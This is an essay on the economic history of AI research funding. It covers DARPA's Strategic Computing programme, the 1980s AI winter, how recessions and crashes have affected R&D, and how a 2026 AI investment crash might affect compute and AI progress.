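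Haigh accepts that any slowdown would have hurt the elite laboratories most. They held the big contracts, and AI researchers relied on large, expensive computers. His figures therefore show that a field can keep growing while its main funder becomes much stricter, but not how fast it would have advanced with more money. They also complicate Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that leaner times mean fewer people building AI. In the 1970s more and more people took up AI, while equipment and the freedom to choose what to work on became scarcer.

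### Why Washington paid for Strategic Computing

The recession of July 1981 to November 1982 was the deepest in the United States since the 1930s. Thirteen months after it ended, President Ronald Reagan signed the law that funded Strategic Computing, DARPA's ten-year programme to build intelligent machines. The timing suggests a possible link, since governments sometimes use military orders to create jobs or become more hostile to rivals in hard times.

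Job creation can easily be ruled out as a reason for the US military programme. The plan that DARPA completed in October 1983 called for 15 to 20 new research communities of about 100 professionals each, or about 2,000 people at most. Most of them would be highly trained, and the country had about 12 million unemployed at the end of 1982.

The wish for more money also predated the recession. Kahn took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. He believed that computer chips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left good researchers unable to pursue them.

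Kahn still needed to give Congress a reason to fund the programme, and a Japanese project provided one. In October 1981 the Japanese Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with human-like intelligence. In September 1982, Kahn proposed a six-year American programme costing between $648 million and $730 million, and justified the expense by competition with Japan. His draft of May 1983 kept much the same core research but named the Soviet Union as the threat instead. Since the justification changed so easily between drafts, it probably wasn't the source of the idea for the programme.

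Neither Kahn nor the director of DARPA, Robert Cooper, took the Japanese threat very seriously. They had been to Japan and thought its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. But Cooper knew the threat would persuade Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", he admitted to Roland and Shiman. Others were sincerely worried. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in a book and then before Congress that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee reminded Cooper what Japan had done to the American car industry and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year.

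The recession may have helped the military programme win funding after all. It had hit American carmakers hard, and Congress might have worried less about Japanese competition in better times. This is a guess that nobody has tested. If it is right, it is an odd example of economic strain increasing funding for military AI, because Congress was acting on a fear of losing markets to Japan, an ally.

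Rivalry with the Soviet Union mattered mainly because it made money available. US defence budgets began to rise significantly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Before leaving office, President Jimmy Carter recommended an increase of $26.4 billion for 1982, and Reagan soon recommended another $32.6 billion. Reagan's advisers wanted a high-technology build-up that would also put pressure on the faltering Soviet economy, and Cooper helped to plan it. Strategic Computing's first-year budget of $50 million was less than a thousandth of the two increases combined. But the programme was not part of an arms race in AI. Roland and Shiman trace its origins to the general build-up, the alarm about Japan and Kahn's ambitions for computing, and a Soviet AI project plays no part in their account.

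Kahn mainly wanted a stronger base of research across computing that industry and the armed forces could both draw on, and he thought it pointless to predict exactly which uses would follow. Cooper also wanted new technology to reach industry, but he didn't believe Congress would pay for a research base with no stated use. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper was the better salesman partly because he was willing to name specific applications. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper had the computer scientist Lynn Conway rewrite the plan with a much stronger military emphasis.

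Other governments also responded to Japan. Britain launched the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, its first large-scale support for AI since Lighthill's report, and the European Community started the ESPRIT research programme. Both were mainly about industrial competition. The Japanese economy was growing when the ministry made the announcement that prompted these responses.

### The projects and the money

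The programme was to build a system for each of the armed services. The Army's Autonomous Land Vehicle would drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. The Air Force's Pilot's Associate would help a pilot with everything from checking the plane's systems to tactics. For the Navy, a battle management system would estimate where enemy forces were, propose attacks, simulate them and draw up an operations plan.

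All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. The planners estimated that the land vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. To see where it was going, it would also need a computer that could carry out 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, compared with 30 million to 40 million for existing machines. The teams building the vehicles therefore had to design them around technology that did not exist yet. If they used only what they could buy, the project would no longer test the new research.

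Some experts said early on that this would not work. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the research company Mitre, recorded their doubts in a Pentagon advisory report in December 1984. Both thought AI was less ready than the plan assumed. A group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected for a different reason, calling the proposed machines "killer robots". Its opposition improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon.

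DARPA intended to spend about $600 million on the first phase of Strategic Computing, beginning with $50 million a year and levelling off at $150 million. It spent about $1 billion over the decade. The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research with and without Strategic Computing, and the difference is the programme's share.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
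|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| All other federal AI research | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| DARPA's AI research, including Strategic Computing | 78 | 112 | 179 | 180 | 187 |

The result for 1984 is almost exactly the $50 million in the plan, which suggests that the top row covers nearly the whole programme. The row's figures add up to $435 million, so more than half of the $1 billion must have come after 1988.

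The programme also changed what kind of AI the government paid for. Officials classed all of Strategic Computing as applied research, and including it raises the applied share of federal AI spending in 1984 from 22% to 58%. The military build-up gave AI researchers far more money than they would otherwise have had, but much of it was tied to specific applications, such as a particular vehicle or cockpit.

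### Deficits, results and a new manager

Reagan had cut taxes while increasing military spending, and the revenue he had predicted did not arrive. In December 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a yearly ceiling on the federal deficit, falling to zero by 1991. If the deficit was set to exceed the ceiling, automatic cuts would follow, half of them from defence. The Supreme Court struck down part of this mechanism in 1986, and Congress replaced it in 1987. Roland and Shiman write that the law nevertheless essentially stopped the defence build-up and disrupted Strategic Computing.

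The yearly figures partly support this. By 1988 the programme had still not come close to $150 million a year, and in 1987 its funding fell by a fifth. But funding for other federal AI research grew by $29 million that year, and DARPA's total for AI barely changed. Some of the fall may therefore reflect how spending was classified, especially as the National Research Council warns that the budget categories were somewhat arbitrary. It is clearer that growth stopped in real terms. DARPA's AI spending more than doubled between 1984 and 1986, then rose by about 4% over the next two years, less than inflation.

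The US economy grew throughout the second half of the 1980s, and the deficits came largely from decisions about taxes and weapons spending. A government can run short of money for military AI even while its economy is growing, if it has already borrowed more than its legislators will tolerate.

But automatic cuts reduce funding for every programme, so they don't explain why DARPA gave up on some projects and kept others. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh writes that speech recognition progressed well while other parts of Strategic Computing disappointed, and that DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987. Contractors on the main projects struggled to meet their milestones, sometimes because the AI fell short and sometimes because they couldn't make it work as part of a larger system.

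Just before this, in November 1987, Jack Schwartz, a mathematician sceptical of expert systems, had replaced Amarel as head of DARPA's computing office. Cooper and Kahn, who had done most to create the programme, had both left in 1985 and were not there to defend it. DARPA gradually turned its attention from thinking machines to high-performance computing, meaning very fast computers for problems such as modelling the weather.

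It is hard to separate the effect of Schwartz's judgement from that of the project's results. A more sympathetic manager might have given the land vehicle another few years, but would still have had to explain the missed milestones. The government's 1988 budget year began in October 1987, so DARPA dropped the vehicle during a year in which Strategic Computing's funding rose by a quarter. A lack of money can't have been the main reason, though it may have contributed, since a programme with the planned $150 million could have funded a failing project for longer.

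### A market collapse in good times

The term "AI winter" dates from this boom. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case in which the autonomous vehicles, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said that some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. His scenario did not include a recession, and there was no recession when the AI winter came.

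In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed. These were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers preferred. Sun Microsystems and other companies had begun to sell general-purpose workstations that ran Lisp well and cost less, so customers had little reason to buy a specialised machine. An industry worth about half a billion dollars largely disappeared within a year. Share prices crashed that October, but the economy expanded from late 1982 until mid-1990.

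Expert systems lost their appeal more slowly. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation said two of its systems, which helped turn customers' orders into working computers, saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, and many found they had to hire new experts to look after programs meant to replace experts.

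Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups with university connections brought both to market. The database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses. Both industries sold to much the same customers in the same economy, so a general shortage of money cannot explain why only the expert-systems industry failed.

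The commercial collapse and the government's retreat were partly connected, though. The National Research Council describes the market for Lisp machines as clearly tied to Strategic Computing, whose ambitions had also attracted private investors. A company that sold AI to businesses could therefore depend indirectly on DARPA's decisions.

### Depending on one agency

From 1984 to 1988, DARPA provided about 70% of federal money for AI research. When one funder is that large, its decisions can easily matter more than the state of the economy. If a funder that provides 70% of a field's income halves its spending, the field loses 35% of its income. If a recession made all the other funders stop paying, the field would lose 30%.

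This kind of dependence can protect researchers from a slump, as it did when DARPA's computing budget rose through the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82. It also exposes them to events unrelated to the economy or the quality of their work, such as the Vietnam War, which changed the terms on which American AI researchers could get money. Haigh thinks early AI was especially vulnerable because it was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers, and had almost nothing to sell that might have attracted other sponsors.

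The effects of a cut depended a good deal on whether someone else would pay. The Stanford Research Institute had committed heavily to robotics, but DARPA's funding for its robot project ran out. Peter Hart, one of the institute's researchers, moved into expert systems and then ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger.

Speech recognition research fared better. It survived the years without DARPA funding partly because IBM kept paying for it, although companies can cut research too, especially in a recession. James and Janet Baker had worked on DARPA's speech programme as students at Carnegie Mellon. In 1975 they moved to IBM, one of the few organisations still trying to recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary. They left in 1979 because they thought IBM was too slow to turn the research into products, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982, during the recession.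 DARPA returned to speech recognition with Strategic Computing and gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a program that could take dictation at a natural speaking pace.

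## What the 2001 and 2008 recessions did to research spending

Company research usually grows more slowly in recessions, and small firms and start-ups that rely on outside money tend to suffer most. Yet deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, had its breakthrough in 2012, while the United States was still recovering slowly from its worst recession since the 1930s.

### Why research might rise or fall

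A recession could push research spending up or down. A company that moves engineers from production to research makes fewer goods, but it loses less in sales during a slump, when it could not have sold all of those goods anyway. The idea that research might therefore rise in bad times is often associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter. But research takes money now and earns it back later, if ever. A company with falling profits has to borrow more of that money just when lenders are most cautious, and it may expect weak sales for whatever it invents.

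*Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2008) puts both effects into a simple model. A firm's ordinary investment is proportional to this year's demand, and its research investment is proportional to the demand it expects next year. Suppose demand is 100 in good times and 80 in bad, and each year has a 75% chance of being like the last. The firm then expects demand of 95 next year if times are good now, and 85 if they are bad. When a slump begins, it cuts ordinary investment by 20% but research by only about 11%, so research falls but makes up a larger share of its investment.

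Suppose lenders cap the firm's research spending at a fixed multiple of this year's earnings. In the slump, the firm has invested a fifth less and earns a fifth less on each unit, so the cap falls by more than a third. A firm that reaches the cap may have to cut research more deeply than anything else.

### Large companies that could afford it

*Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?* (Barlevy, 2005) compared US recessions with company research and development (R&D) from 1954 to 2002. In almost every recession year, growth fell in either inflation-adjusted spending or research staff numbers. The exception was the early 1980s, when R&D kept growing at its earlier rate.

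If a lack of credit caused these slowdowns, companies with plenty of money should have avoided them. Barlevy looked at publicly traded firms with at least $50 million in cash or $150 million in net worth. Their R&D growth fell even more sharply in recessions than other firms' did, including in the early 1980s. Such firms strongly affect total R&D, since companies with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of privately funded industrial R&D between 1957 and 1998.

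Barlevy argues that firms prefer to invent during booms when they expect rivals to copy and improve on their inventions. If an invention earns 100 a year in good times and 50 in bad, and rivals overtake it after two years, launching it into a two-year slump halves its value. An invention that earned money for 20 years would lose only 5%. Firms could do the research in a slump and wait to reveal it, but in practice they tend to patent early. Barlevy developed the argument in a formal model in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2004; final version 2007).

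Later tests confirm that R&D rises and falls with the economy, but they give weaker support to Barlevy's explanation. In 2014 the economists Kira Fabrizio and Ulya Tsolmon found that R&D followed the economy most closely in industries where products soon became obsolete and patents gave little protection, as Barlevy's theory predicts. But they had treated missing R&D figures as zeros, which created large jumps in the data. *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited* (van Ophem, Giersbergen and colleagues, 2019) handled the gaps more carefully and found that R&D still followed the economy, but that dependence on outside finance affected how closely it did so, while obsolescence and patent protection no longer made a difference.

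### French firms that missed a payment

Aghion and colleagues had a more direct way to identify firms that could not borrow. When a French firm fails to pay a supplier, its bank must report this within four business days. Other banks can see the report, which makes it harder for the firm to get a loan. The study followed about 13,000 firms, with a median of about 30 employees, from 1993 to 2004. Each year, about 7% missed a payment.

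R&D made up about 5% of the average firm's investment. Among firms with no recent missed payment, a 10% fall in sales raised that share by about 0.2 percentage points, as the Schumpeterian theory predicts. Among firms that had missed a payment the year before, the same fall lowered it by about 0.25 points. When sales recovered, these firms did not make up for the cut by raising the share more than others did, so a bad year left them with less research overall. A missed payment mattered mainly in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, which suggests that limited access to credit was the cause.

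The French and American results are easier to reconcile than they look, because research can shrink in a slump while taking a larger share of the budget, as in the model. Aghion and colleagues found that R&D spending rose and fell with sales even among firms that could borrow, though less than spending on buildings and machines did. The published version of the study, *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), describes R&D investment itself as countercyclical when firms can borrow. In both versions, credit problems make R&D investment more procyclical.

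The French measure covers only the part of R&D spending that firms record as an investment. It leaves out much of researchers' pay, which is steadier, so total research spending probably moved less than this measure did.

If credit matters this much, a banking crisis should do more damage than a stock-market crash. A study by Bryan Hardy and Can Sever, summarised by the Washington think tank ITIF (2020), compared industries after different kinds of crisis. In the four years after a banking crisis, patenting fell by 9.3% more in industries that relied heavily on outside finance than in others. Other kinds of crisis had no such effect. This is a reason to expect that the 2008 recession, when banks failed, did more harm to research than the 2001 recession.

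### Start-ups

Start-ups have few profits to fall back on, and many depend on venture capital, money from funds that buy stakes in young companies. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) examined 2.68 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2017. Venture-backed firms held about 3.6% of them, and that share fell by about a twentieth in recessions.

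The quality of the patents fell more. A patent from a venture-backed firm was about 2.5 times as likely as other patents to be among the most-cited 1% in normal times, but only about twice as likely in recessions. The whole decline came from early-stage start-ups, whose patents also drew less on basic science during recessions.

Venture capital funds seem to have caused this drop in patent quality mainly by choosing different companies. They made about 30% fewer early-stage deals in recessions, but about as many late-stage ones. Firms that patented in both good and bad times showed no drop in quality. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession were largely spared, which suggests that a shortage of money mattered more than a shortage of good ideas. A later version of the study, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), traces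 the effect to start-up hubs, where funds turned to less inventive firms that were closer to making a profit.

Innovative start-ups founded during the 2008 recession survived more often than others and later invented more, partly because their inventors had fewer other jobs to leave for.

### Automation in hard times

Firms do seem to use recessions to retrain staff, reorganise and install new machines. Barlevy's theory can explain why they treat these activities differently from research, because a firm that buys an existing machine gives its rivals nothing new to copy.

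The economists Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) compared online job advertisements from 2007 with those from 2010 to 2015. In US cities that the 2008 recession had hit hard, employers raised their requirements for education and experience more than employers elsewhere, and the gap remained in 2015. Investment in computers was also higher where requirements rose most. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that the recession had sped up the replacement of routine work. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu had earlier found that nearly all the loss of routine American jobs since the mid-1980s took place around recessions.

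The pattern may be mainly American. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) studied recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did not regain jobs more slowly in recent decades. Firms also have to pay for automation, and worldwide sales of industrial robots fell from about 113,000 in 2008 to 60,000 in 2009, then recovered to about 120,000 in 2010. So a recession may give firms a stronger reason to automate but also lead them to put off buying the machines.

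An insurer that replaces clerks with software already on the market does not advance AI itself. Its payments may help the supplier fund research, but in a recession the supplier will probably lose other customers.

### The dot-com crash

The Nasdaq, a stock index weighted toward technology companies, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Venture capital investment in the United States fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. The recession was mild and lasted from March to November 2001, so most of these declines came from a financial crash in one industry.

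After the crash, venture funds that had invested heavily in information technology were more likely than other funds to stop supporting their biotechnology companies and other firms outside computing, according to work by Richard Townsend cited by Howell and colleagues. Industrial R&D fell by about 4% in 2002, which was then the largest drop since the National Science Foundation's records began in 1953. The recession was probably not the only cause, because growth in research jobs, as Barlevy notes, had begun to slow several years earlier.

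Most failed websites had built little, but telephone and cable companies had laid fibre-optic lines for traffic that never came. According to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, almost everyone believed internet traffic was growing tenfold each year, when it was only doubling. After three years, traffic would be 1,000 times its original level at the assumed rate, but eight times at the actual rate. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value.

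The telecom slump also hurt AI research directly. AT&T's laboratories had been a centre for neural networks, the kind of program that deep learning uses. Yann LeCun, who had developed networks there that read handwritten cheques, left in 2002 as the company shrank, and soon moved to New York University. The number of new computer science majors at American research universities also roughly halved between 2000 and 2007, a decline that continued long after the recession had ended.

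A change in one funder's policy could hurt academic researchers as much as a recession, as it had in the 1970s. DARPA's funding for university computer scientists fell from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, though its total computing budget rose slightly. The drop had little to do with the economy, as the agency was moving towards secret and short-term work while the country was at war.

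The fibre stayed in the ground after its owners went bankrupt, and new companies bought it cheaply. Much of the original cost had gone into digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades and can take newer cable. Cheap bandwidth helped people put enormous numbers of pictures and videos online. Years later, AI researchers trained their systems on that material, so the telecom crash probably helped AI, though only indirectly.

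### Research after 2008

The 2008 recession lasted from December 2007 to June 2009. R&D carried out by US companies fell from about $291 billion in 2008 to $279 billion in 2010, or 4%, then reached $302 billion in 2012. Spending on buildings and equipment fell several times as much, which fits the French finding that research is steadier than other investment. Companies' circumstances differed widely. Venture capital investment fell by about a third in 2009. Google, which ended that year with more than $24 billion in cash and securities, spent slightly more on R&D than in 2008, then raised that spending by nearly a third in 2010.

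Nvidia, which then made most of its money from graphics chips for video games, is an even clearer example. Its revenue fell by 19% in the two years to January 2010, and it lost money in both, yet it raised R&D spending by 31%. It could afford this because it had over $1 billion in cash and little debt. Part of the money went into CUDA, software it had released in 2007 that let programmers use its graphics chips for scientific calculations.

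Governments also intervened to support research. Barlevy had doubted that easier credit would persuade large firms to do more research in recessions, and had suggested subsidies, while warning that firms might take the money without doing more research. The American stimulus law of February 2009 instead gave its research money mainly to public science agencies. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, received about $10.4 billion, roughly a third of their usual annual budget. The National Science Foundation received $3 billion, nearly half of its usual annual budget. ARPA-E, a new energy research agency, received its first $400 million.

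The agencies had to commit most of this money by September 2010. After that, Congress turned to reducing the deficit, and in March 2013 automatic cuts took 5% from the National Institutes of Health. Public research funding was therefore countercyclical at the bottom of the slump but became tighter while the recovery was still weak. (The cuts fell on military budgets too.)

### Deep learning in a weak recovery

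In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to identify what was in photographs. Given five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up 26.2%. The result persuaded most of the field to take up deep learning.

The experiment cost very little, and no large private investor had to approve it. Krizhevsky trained the network in five to six days on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades with modest support from Canadian public funds. The 1.2 million training images came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had gathered from the internet and paid online workers to label. Little of the credit belongs to the American stimulus, because the work was done in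 Canada.

Cheap graphics chips could also greatly reduce the cost of training neural networks. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford showed that a graphics chip could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion adjustable connections on 1,000 machines. A year later, Ng and his colleagues trained one of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

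The recession did not affect most of what this research depended on. Gamers had paid for the chips, the internet supplied the pictures, and a few academics could run the experiments. Cash-rich companies then spread the method quickly. Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013 and hired all three researchers. One breakthrough in a weak recovery shows only that a recession need not stop a cheap line of research. Deep learning might have arrived sooner in a stronger economy, with more research jobs and start-ups.

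### What carries over to large data centres

Academics can no longer train the most advanced AI models cheaply by making clever use of gaming hardware, as they did with AlexNet. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took tens of millions of times as much computation as AlexNet, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 the large technology companies were each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on AI chips and data centres, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*.

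Rich companies could still keep funding some of this work through a slump, as Google and Nvidia did after 2008, but they have less to spare. Before the AI boom, several large technology companies held large cash reserves that they left unspent. By June 2025, five of the biggest were putting 60% of the cash from their operations into capital expenditure, and some were borrowing heavily. This makes them more like the French firms that depended on lenders, though their credit is far better. Chipmakers are also more exposed to a fall in AI spending, which would reduce their own research money. Gamers kept buying Nvidia's products whether or not neural networks worked, but AI companies are now the main customers for advanced AI chips.

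Leftover equipment would help less than the fibre did. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that AI chips wear out and fall behind newer ones within a few years. He doubts that cheap three-year-old chips would let newcomers challenge the largest companies, which could afford the newest ones. Transformer mentions a more hopeful possibility, that AI companies with enough money and conviction could buy computing power very cheaply after a crash and speed up their own research. They would have to buy it before the chips lost their value.

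Small experiments have survived recessions best. A university group can still test a new training method on a small model, and cheap second-hand chips would let it run more tests. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and only a large training run can show which. A slump might therefore leave researchers with many promising ideas but too little compute to test them on large models.

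## The AI investment boom and how far a crash would slow progress

A crash in AI investment would slow AI progress mainly by leaving researchers with less compute than they would otherwise have had. The shortage would begin well after share prices fell, and its severity would depend on who had been paying for the compute and whether they could keep paying.

### Who pays for the data centres

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do much of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The companies also raised their spending forecasts for the whole year.

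| Billions of dollars | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts leave at most $225 billion for the last quarter, not much more than they spent in the third. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, so spending can be delayed even when a company has the money.

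Profits from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet) probably still cover more than half of this, but borrowing is growing fast. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicted that AI investment would outgrow companies' cash flows and push them towards debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that by November the Bank of England expected large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry is borrowing more than the British government if chipmakers and data-centre operators are included.

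Technology companies also take on obligations that are harder to count than bonds. A special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project, might borrow $10 billion to build a data centre for a technology company. The technology company signs a long lease and may promise to cover the lenders' losses. The loan appears in the vehicle's accounts, but the technology company owes the rent whether or not it still needs the chips. The Bank of England puts the large technology companies' debts and commitments of this kind at more than $4 trillion, over five times the four companies' capital expenditure for 2026. In Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such structures hide the real risk.

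After a crash, these commitments would keep construction going for a while, because cancelling them would also cost money. Later, they would leave the companies with less cash for new projects.

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors because they have spent more than they earned for most of their existence. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion, and OpenAI announced $110 billion in investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia makes the chips inside them, so some of their investment was likely to return to them as sales.

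Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the lab, but no outside customer has paid anything. The deal works out if the lab later earns enough from its own customers. Otherwise the chipmaker loses both the value of its stake and a large buyer.

### Can revenue justify the spending?

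Customers are buying AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth in October 2026. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) attributes this growth to demand for AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

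The spending has to generate a lot of revenue, though. If $730 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a return of 8%, the equipment must bring in about $183 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. The true figure is lower, since buildings outlast chips and some of the money pays for things like Amazon's warehouses. But anything bought in 2027 will have to earn its own return on top of that.

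Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of roughly $50 billion a year in early 2026. If that doubled every year, it would reach $200 billion in early 2028. The cloud companies also have many other customers. Revenue could therefore justify the investment if it keeps growing very fast for several years.

It is hard to tell whether it will from how businesses use AI now. Carollo and colleagues, in the same Federal Reserve paper, find that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and its effect on national productivity is still small. This may leave plenty of room for growth, or it may mean that most firms have found little use for AI despite having had several years to look.

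Cloud revenue is also an imperfect measure of demand from final customers. When a customer pays a lab $100 and the lab pays a cloud company $70 for computing, adding the two revenues together counts $70 twice. If the lab pays with investors' money, there may be no final customer behind the sale. The evidence for current demand is therefore much stronger than the evidence that demand will fill data centres due to open in 2028.

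Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of AI investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US output a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That would be a larger share of the economy than the American booms in railways, motorways and telecommunications.

A crash could happen even if the optimists are right about AI. The Irish Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026) reserves "bubble" for prices above any rational estimate of future returns, and calls AI a boom that may turn into a bust. On the European Central Bank's blog in August, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), in *The AI boom*, argued that a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. (They were giving their own views, not the bank's.)

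They explain why with an older theory of technological revolutions. While a technology is not yet widely used, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by also owning shares in other industries. Once the whole economy depends on it, its failure would hurt everything they own, so they demand a higher return for taking the risk. A share expected to earn $10 a year indefinitely is worth $200 to an investor who wants 5% a year, but only $143 to one who wants 7%. Its price would therefore fall by 29% if expected profits stayed the same, though enough growth in profits could offset the fall. Andersson and colleagues also describe a second way prices could fall, in which overconfident investors bid them too high and then lose confidence.

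Share prices were already swinging widely in November 2026. On 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres in local ballots, the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). An index of chipmakers' shares fell by as much as 11.2%, and shares in the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices dropped 15%. Reuters compared the day with the tariff scare of April 2025, while Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, compared it with the pandemic. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the wider Nasdaq had entered a correction, normally a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Later that month, its companies lost more than $4 trillion in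 a week and then recovered part of it.

A fall in prices becomes an AI crash only if AI companies also lose access to funding. In late November the Bank of England still expected them to need more financing in 2027 than in 2026.

### What a crash would do to the rest of the economy

If an AI crash caused a recession, AI companies would lose customers as well as investors. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the danger is smaller than the size of the boom suggests. Spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US output. Spending above the earlier trend makes up about 1.3% of output, and Furman entered that amount into the Federal Reserve's large economic forecasting model.

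Furman assumed that three-quarters of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad. Imports add nothing to American output, so he estimated that the building boom by itself had raised output by only about 0.3%. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute in Washington, points out that people also spend more when their shares rise. Including the stock market boom raises Furman's estimate to 0.6%.

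The Federal Reserve's model works much the same way in reverse. If the building stopped and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. Some other industries might benefit. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and lower interest rates after a crash could help it recover.

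But this model is weak on the links most likely to turn a crash into a crisis. Furman, in *What If?*, warns that it handles the financial system poorly and may understate effects because its estimates come largely from calm periods. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, focuses mostly on those links. The Bank calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks stress is becoming more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to another. For example, a fund that had borrowed to buy AI shares might have to sell government bonds to repay its loans. That would push up governments' borrowing costs, which were already close to their highest in two decades in several rich countries.

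The damage would also spread to other countries. Households in the euro area hold about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through index funds, and may not realise how concentrated those funds are. Andersson and colleagues think that governments and central banks have much less room to respond than they had after the dot-com crash. Even so, the Bank of England found that the sell-offs of autumn 2026 had so far caused little trouble in other markets.

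A crash without a recession is quite possible, and it would hurt AI development less than a crash with one. Google and Meta would still earn about as much from advertising, and Amazon from retail. Companies that sell only AI computing would be in much more trouble.

### From compute to time horizons

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute.

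An AI system's time horizon, *Y*, depends on the compute used to train it, *C*, and on the quality of its algorithms, *A*. If *A* doubles, a lab can get the same result with half the compute, so only the product of the two matters:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Let *g* stand for a yearly growth rate, measured as the change in the logarithm. If *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, then:

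*g*(*Y*) = *ε* × [*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)]

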